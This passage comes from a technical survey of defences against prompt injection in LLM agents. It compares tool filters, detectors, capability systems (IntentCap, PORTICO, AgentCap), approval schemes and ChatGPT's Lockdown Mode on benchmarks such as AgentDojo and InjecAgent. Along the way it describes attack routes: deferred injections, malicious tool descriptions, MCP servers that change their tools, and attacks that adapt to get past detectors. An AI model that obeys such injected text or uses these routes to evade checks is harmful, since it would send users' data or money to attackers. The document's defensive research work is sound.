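Withholding tools did not measurably reduce GPT-4o's benign utility, but it reduced Gemma's by 20.8 points. Gemma also completed fewer of the user's tasks under attack with the tool filter than without it (49.7% against 64.9%). Yu and colleagues explain that the filter chooses tools once for the whole task and removed some that the task turned out to need. That must be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o had no measurable loss.

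How well the tools are chosen depends on the model choosing them. Yu and colleagues used an open model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to run on their own hardware. This model may be worse than GPT-4o at predicting which tools a request will require.

The suites also differ. Banking requests often refer the agent to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file", so the request may not reveal every step. Banking is also hard to secure, because seven of the nine attack goals need only a payment to the attacker. Whenever the user wants to pay somebody, the filter has to keep the payment tool, and the attacker can use it too. This probably explains much of the 11.8%.

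The samples are also small. Yu and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times, so a loss of 20.8 points is 10 runs out of 48, and making four tasks impossible would be enough to cause it. Shavit ran each task once, and the interval for the tool filter is wide enough to include a moderate loss. Shavit also pools the four suites, so the table doesn't show how GPT-4o did on banking alone. Running both models on the same suite would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

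Shavit's new system gives another estimate of how often a model leaves out a necessary tool. For each request, GPT-5.2 lists the tools the task should need, again without seeing any tool output, and fixed code refuses calls to anything else. The lists included about four of the 11 to 28 available tools. When Shavit compared them with GPT-4o's attack-free runs, about 15% of the runs had used a tool missing from the list.

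If every such run counts as a failure, benign utility falls from 67.1% to 60.1%, but AgentDojo's tool filter left it unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent with fewer tools finds another way to do the task, which a comparison with old logs can't show. Another is that GPT-4o kept more tools than GPT-5.2 did. An estimated 9.6% of attacks succeeded against Shavit's list, about the same as against the tool filter.

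Shavit also reduced withholding by letting the agent use any tool that only reads the user's own data, whether or not it was on the list, because the harmful step in nearly every attack was a write or a message to the outside. This cut the share of legitimate tasks with a refused call from 16.2% to 8.8% without increasing the number of attacks that reached their harmful step. Shavit did not exempt the tool that opens web pages, because an agent can send data out in the address it requests. In a stricter version of the system, exempting that tool as well raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

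### Better detectors and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's classifier is old, and its false alarms may not be typical of newer ones. *CT0* (2026), which presents a family of security models, tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks, for a total of 64 attacked runs.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 64) | Tasks completed without an attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
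| System-1 guard | 4 | 13 |
| System-2 guard | 2 | 22 |

Like the old classifier, the System-1 guard stopped most attacks but lost ten legitimate tasks, while the System-2 guard lost only one. The sample is small, but it shows that a detector doesn't have to reduce utility much, so the gap between 42.1% and 69.7% in Shavit's table is partly due to one classifier from 2024.

A plain text rule did even better against the attacks in the same test, stopping them in all 64 attacked tasks. It could do so because there were only two attacks and their wording never changed. A defence can score well on a test like this just by recognising that wording, which a real attacker can easily change. But with the rule in place, the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks, compared with 42 when it had no guard.

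*AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks that adapt to the defence, and tests them against defences including detectors and Progent, the system in which a model writes rules on tools and arguments for each task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent on a second set of tasks, AgentDyn, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against two detectors, from 6.6% to 14.8% for PIGuard and from 8.2% to 19.1% for ProtectAI's classifier. Adapting the attacks made relatively little difference against Progent.

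This result is expected, because rewording a message doesn't add a permission to a rule. It is also the most direct evidence that restricting actions holds up better than detection once the attacker adapts to the defence.

Neither approach left a usable agent, though. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack. With Progent it completed fewer than 7%, although Progent had preserved utility on the original AgentDojo tasks. Some of Progent's resistance to attacks may therefore come from rules too narrow to let the agent do much at all. With the classifier, the agent completed even fewer tasks, 1.7%, and 19.1% of the adapted attacks still succeeded.

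### The Network Intent Layer on InjecAgent

The evaluation in *Unexpressible, Not Filtered* uses InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 that an attacker might want to trigger, which gives 1,054 cases. In each case, the model receives a user's request and a tool result that contains an injection. Debenedetti and colleagues criticise this format because the model gets the tool result directly and never has to plan or finish a real task.

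NILScript ran the cases with two models and with both a standard and a reinforced version of the injection, for 4,216 evaluations in total. It ran each one twice, first with the agent calling tools directly and then through the Network Intent Layer, Elkhider's protocol in which the agent can only propose declared operations. The agents that called tools directly made unauthorised writes in 0% to 4.46% of cases, depending on the setting, while those that went through the layer made none. The agents completed every legitimate task both ways.

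This evidence is weaker than the large number of evaluations suggests. Even in the worst setting, only 47 of 1,054 attacks (4.46%) gave the layer anything to stop, and in at least one setting none did. NILScript describes its raw rates as "harness-specific". Its test asked the model for a single decision instead of following InjecAgent's usual two steps, and the InjecAgent paper reported a rate of 24% for GPT-4. The wording of the attacks may also matter. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried InjecAgent's injection on AgentDojo, it succeeded in only 5.7% of cases, while the note that claims to come from the user succeeded about ten times as often.

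A bigger problem is what the zero measures. Under the protocol, a write $w$ reaches the shop's data only if the adapter declares the operation and somebody approves the proposal:

$$\text{committed}(w) \implies \text{declared}(w) \wedge \text{approved}(w)$$

If an unauthorised write means one that nobody approved, the rate has to be zero whenever the code works as designed, whatever the attack or model. The test would then be a check for bugs. That is worth doing, but 4,216 persuasive messages are a poor way to look for bugs in code that never reads them. A tester would learn more from a few dozen malformed or out-of-order requests.

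The abstract of *Unexpressible, Not Filtered* mentions "an anti-tautology discipline", so Elkhider evidently saw the danger of a circular test. To avoid circularity, a test has to judge each write by something other than approval, such as whether it served the attacker's goal. A result of zero is then informative, but its meaning depends on which operations the adapter declared and who approved the writes.

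An attack that needs an undeclared operation fails no matter who the approver is, but one that uses a declared operation fails only if the approver rejects it. A test program that rejects every write outside the user's task would produce an attack success rate of zero and still let every legitimate task through. It could do this only because it already knows which writes are legitimate, while a real approver has to work that out from a preview.

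NILScript describes approval as a human decision, but its summary of the benchmark mentions no human participants. The best available evidence on approvers is discouraging. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If the shop's staff did no better, and every hijacked call named a declared operation, the rate in the worst setting would be

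$$4.46\% \times (1 - 0.136) \approx 3.9\%$$

which is barely an improvement on having no approval step. A clear preview of a refund may be much easier to judge than a shell command, so the shop's staff could do far better than this. Nobody can tell from the InjecAgent result.

The test also has no detector. It compares the layer only with an undefended agent, so it can't show that making an action unexpressible works better than filtering, which is the claim in the title. A more useful version would have the approver accept everything, so that only the declared set could stop an attack, and would vary how many of the attacker's 62 tools the adapter declares. Adding a detector as a third condition would allow the comparison with filtering.

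### When the agent ignores the attack

Shavit wanted to confirm the replayed results with a live agent, GPT-5.2. In a pilot of 20 runs with no defence, the injected text reached the agent every time, but the agent never obeyed it. Shavit didn't run the defended versions because there were no successful attacks to prevent. With only 20 runs, the true rate of obedience could still be as high as about 14%, but other recent models have also resisted these attacks, so Zhou and colleagues had to simulate an obedient agent to test their type system.

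Gemma-4-26B followed the same attack in 46.5% of the banking cases, so the benchmark is still useful for testing smaller open models. For the strongest models, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is now weak evidence that the defence around them works, and it doesn't prove that the models themselves are safe. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks written for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the known ones. That model is old, but AgentDojo's default attack is older, and developers have had two years to train against it.

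The estimates for Shavit's own system are harder to interpret than the figures for AgentDojo's built-in defences because they depend on replay. Shavit took logs of an undefended agent and checked whether the system would have refused its first harmful call. Like any test on logs, this leaves out what the agent would do after a refusal, so Shavit warns that it overstates security. It also understates utility, because it counts a legitimate task as failed when the agent might have recovered.

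AgentDojo's scoring can also mislead. Yu and colleagues found 11 Slack cases in which AgentDojo recorded a successful attack even though their gate had refused all three of the attacker's calls. For that goal, the scoring code checks which calls the agent issued, not what happened in the workspace. AgentDojo also recorded successful attacks in two office cases where the agent kept retrying refused calls until the conversation exceeded the model's length limit. Such errors make a defence look worse if it refuses calls but lets the agent keep working. A detector that aborts the run would avoid them, because the agent could not retry.

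Each AgentDojo case contains a single task, which makes the tool filter look more effective than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in a longer session, an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that needs the right tool. In the shop, the agent might read a planted instruction while handling a parcel enquiry, when it has no access to refunds, and follow it an hour later when a member of staff asks for a refund. Clearing the agent's context between tasks would remove the instruction before then.

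AgentDojo's tools are also narrow functions for things like mail, calendars and payments, so withholding one usually stops the agent from doing a particular thing. A tool filter that left the agent a command line would protect much less than these results suggest.

All of these tests also assume the user is honest. The tool filter chooses tools based on the user's request, so if a dishonest clerk asks the shop's agent to refund a friend's orders, the filter will keep the refund tool.

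## Who decides what is declared, and what the restriction costs

A dispatcher enforces its list of operations whether or not the list is sensible. If somebody puts `delete_customer` on it by mistake, the agent can delete customers. An attacker who can't get past the dispatcher may therefore try to influence whoever writes the list, who could be a developer, a user, a model or an outside tool supplier.

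### Developers and users

A developer usually writes the list before the agent reads anything hostile, so no customer's message can change it. An attacker would have to alter the shop's code or get the developer to install a harmful tool. But the developer doesn't know which task will come next, so the list has to cover all of them. Developers also commonly import whole sets of related tools instead of single ones, which makes the list longer. Li, Liao and Cui (2025) note in *Les Dissonances* that the documentation of LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, recommends this so that the agent doesn't lack a tool it needs. A developer who only wants the agent to read mail may therefore also declare a tool that sends it.

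A user who grants permissions during the work knows the task better. An attacker would have to mislead the user about what a permission covers, or change what it covers after the user grants it. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a tool that supplies a daily wallpaper. The provider later changes it to also search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the user may never see a new approval request.

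### Tool servers that change their lists

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can also add or rewrite tools while an agent is using it. In the protocol's July 2026 version, each tool list comes with a suggested limit on how long the agent's software may keep its copy, and the software can subscribe to notices of changes. The code editor Zed reloads the tools automatically when it receives a notice, according to Sørnes and Zubiaga in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Users of another editor, Cursor, complained in a forum thread, *MCP*, that it ignored the notices. If a server offers only a login tool at first, they then have to restart the session to get the other tools.

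Ignoring notices is inconvenient, but it keeps unreviewed tools out of a running session. With automatic reloading, an attacker who controls the server, or software it depends on, can change what the model reads about its tools. *MCP-38* (2026) reported in March that the protocol had no cryptographic check on tool definitions and that the programs using it didn't alert users when a definition changed.

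One remedy is pinning, in which the agent's software stores the approved definition and rejects any other. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes a scanner that does this before deployment. Pinning would keep a supplier's new `merge_customers` out of the shop's agent until somebody reviewed it. But the definition covers only the tool's name, description and parameters, and the code behind the tool can change while these stay the same. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's declared effects with its observed ones before admitting it, and then authorises each call separately. A server could still get in by behaving well until it has passed the test, so the shop should also limit the data and credentials that each server receives.

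### A model that chooses tools for each task

A model can pick a much shorter list of tools than a developer can, because it knows the current request. AgentDojo's tool filter works this way. The model chooses the tools before it reads any hostile email, but it reads the tools' descriptions, which their suppliers write.

Li and colleagues tested this with malicious tools disguised as helpers for ten real ones. Without a defence, in 78% of attempts the agent used a malicious tool designed to run before the real one. A tool filter reduced this only to 67%, and more insistent descriptions of the malicious tools raised it back to about 78%. When a user asked for a stock price, the filter also wrongly removed the real search engine along with the malicious tool, apparently because the model classed a search as unnecessary.

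A misleading description can also affect how the model uses *other* tools. In the shop, the description of a parcel-tracking tool might lead the agent to issue a refund, even if the agent never tracks a parcel. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, built a defence called Tool-Guard that separates the descriptions from each other:

1. All tools start in one group, and the model proposes a call.
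2. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. This check never sees the tool descriptions.
3. If the call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the model tried to call into a second group.
4. The model then plans twice, each time seeing only one group's descriptions, and Tool-Guard picks between the two proposals and checks the result again.

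If the refund tool moves to the second group, the agent can still issue refunds, but it decides whether to do so without seeing the parcel tracker's description. In repeated tests on AgentDojo with three older models, between 0.4% and 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Tool-Guard. The strongest attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without a defence. The check in step 2 is a learned filter, so these rates are not guaranteed. Tool-Guard also used about 45% more tokens and took 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent.

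Shi and colleagues also tried hiding the suspected tools from the model instead of planning with them separately. GPT-4o then completed 62.9% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 72.2%, and 41.2% under attack, down from 58.8%. Hiding the tools stopped no more attacks than planning with them separately. The tool that fails the check is often a legitimate one that the task needs, and the fault is in another tool's description.

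### Permissions with more than one source

Sometimes different sources should decide different parts of a call. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The PDFs should determine what the tables contain, but not which repository receives the report.

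In their system, IntentCap, a language model proposes a short-lived permission for one operation. Fixed code then checks that every part of the permission comes from the source that owns it:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure |
| Tool declarations | The parameters of the call and the credentials it uses |
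| Files and results read during the task | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

To specify a repository, the model has to point to where the user's request names it. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, the user's request doesn't mention that repository, so the code refuses the call. The model can propose a narrower permission than the user gave but never a wider one, and any subagent gets a narrower one still.

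Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 recorded security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence for keeping the sources apart, but the team has not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent or tried attacks that adapt to the system.

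The ownership rules can also prevent actions that the user wants. Like the NOMOS gate, IntentCap would presumably block payment of a bill whose account number appears only in a file. Its prototype doesn't accept a destination from a document that the user pastes into a message.

### Permissions that end with the subtask

A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes and keep access to it all day. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws such access when the reason for it ends. In his main example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to one file of a program and finds that it must also change a second file:

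1. Before the task, somebody writes a contract. It states what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never touch.
2. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO adds a temporary reference to the file to the agent's tools.
3. The agent edits the file through that reference.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO removes the reference. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

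Only trusted events, such as a test result or a person's approval, can end or renew access. The agent's own statement that it has finished a step doesn't count.

PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after access had ended. An otherwise identical system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. Since the two systems differ only in that rule, this result mostly confirms that the code works. The cost figures are more informative. The table shows the share of 185 runs, five on each of 37 coding jobs, that Qwen3-Coder 30B completed:

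| What the agent could use | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Everything, or a broad fixed list | 97% |
| Only the contract's starting set | 21% |
| The starting set, plus temporary access on request | 87% |

The starting set failed so often because many jobs needed a file outside it. Allowing requests for more access recovered most of the loss without any contract violations. On real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model when PORTICO withdrew access during the task, and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write, which could be the largest burden for a company with many kinds of task.

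PORTICO also provides a rare direct test of whether hiding an action adds anything to blocking it. In one version, the agent could formulate calls only for what it currently had permission to use. In the other, it could propose a much wider range of calls, and the same gate refused the forbidden ones. Over 20 runs each, neither version carried out a forbidden action, and both completed five jobs. The agent made 84 refused attempts with the wider range and 67 with the narrower one. In a second comparison, with eight runs each, it made 39 with the wider range and 48 with the narrower one. Hiding the actions therefore made no difference to safety in these tests, and its effect on the number of attempts is unclear.

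### Signed permissions for single calls

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues a permission for each call. Fixed code checks the call against a policy and, if it passes, signs a token that specifies the agent, the action, the resource, an expiry time and a number of uses. A second program verifies the token before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already have permission to read the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source. An agent can pass a token to a subagent, but only for the same action and resource, and the subagent's token can't last longer or allow more uses than the agent's own.

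AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default the score $t$ starts at 0.8, each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1:

$$t \to 0.7\,t \ \text{ after a refusal}, \qquad t \to t + 0.01\,(1 - t) \ \text{ after a normal action}$$

Three refusals lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent can no longer change anything after the second refusal and loses all its permissions after the third. This limits an attacker's attempts, but hostile text can also shut the agent down by provoking three refused calls. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so under the default settings an agent needs 79 normal actions after one refused call before it can pay anyone again.

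On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Benign utility fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Progent, using rules a model wrote for each task, stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o but completed 68.0% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Some of this advantage may come from how Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies. They used the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, whereas a real shop can't read its customers' requests in advance.

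A policy this detailed can also contradict itself. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies before use. In a customer service policy with only eight permissions, the program found that no agent could ever obtain `delete_customer`, because the rules about which permissions an agent must already hold conflicted with the rules about which ones it may not hold together. The program can find such contradictions, but somebody still has to decide whether staff agents should be able to delete customers.

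### Approval requests

When a rule stops a legitimate call, the software can ask a person to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, 2026) argues that this changes how the drawbacks of restrictions should be measured. Earlier studies compared a restricted agent that could get no approvals with an unrestricted agent that needed none. In practice, many products ask the user before every consequential action, and restrictions can make most of those requests unnecessary.

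Their agent, Prudentia, builds on a system called FIDES. Both FIDES and CaMeL label data and keep untrusted text in variables that the planning model can't see, but FIDES lets the model open a variable when it needs the contents to decide what to do. Once the model opens one, the agent needs approval for every consequential call, because the text may have influenced the call. FIDES doesn't give the model these rules, and the model sometimes opens variables unnecessarily. Prudentia gives the model the rules and makes it justify opening a variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

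Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse the text itself. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. If the agent opens it without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user reads the email and endorses it, the agent can do all ten jobs without further approval.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four designs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using the older model o3-mini. They counted approval requests only on the tasks that the agent completed:

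| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when data labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second benchmark, where the agent only had to upvote or comment on a post, Prudentia needed no approvals because nothing in the post affected what the agent had to do. Tasks that depend on untrusted text remain difficult, and even with better planning, someone must still decide whether to trust that text.

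These figures assume that the person approves every legitimate request and rejects every malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, and Anthropic's participants let most of the dangerous commands through. Fewer requests might make people read more carefully, but this study didn't test that. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious. If the user misses an injection in the email, the software treats the whole text as trusted, and the calls that follow go ahead without another request.

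### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI openly accepts these losses in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode switches off tools by fixed rule so that a prompt injection can't use them to send a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and in June began offering it to individual users, including those on the free plan.

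In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network that could carry stolen data. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads among the features the user loses. Search results may also be out of date or unavailable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

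Lockdown Mode protects only against the last step of an attack, when the data leaves. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Data could also leave through connected apps, since they may have their own network access. Many companies can't work without these apps, so administrators choose which ones stay on and what each can do, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). A company's protection therefore depends partly on how carefully its administrator chooses.

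Individual users can also turn the mode off for a single conversation when they need a missing feature, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. An injection can't switch the tools back on by itself, but it can still influence the answer, which could include text meant to persuade the user to do so.
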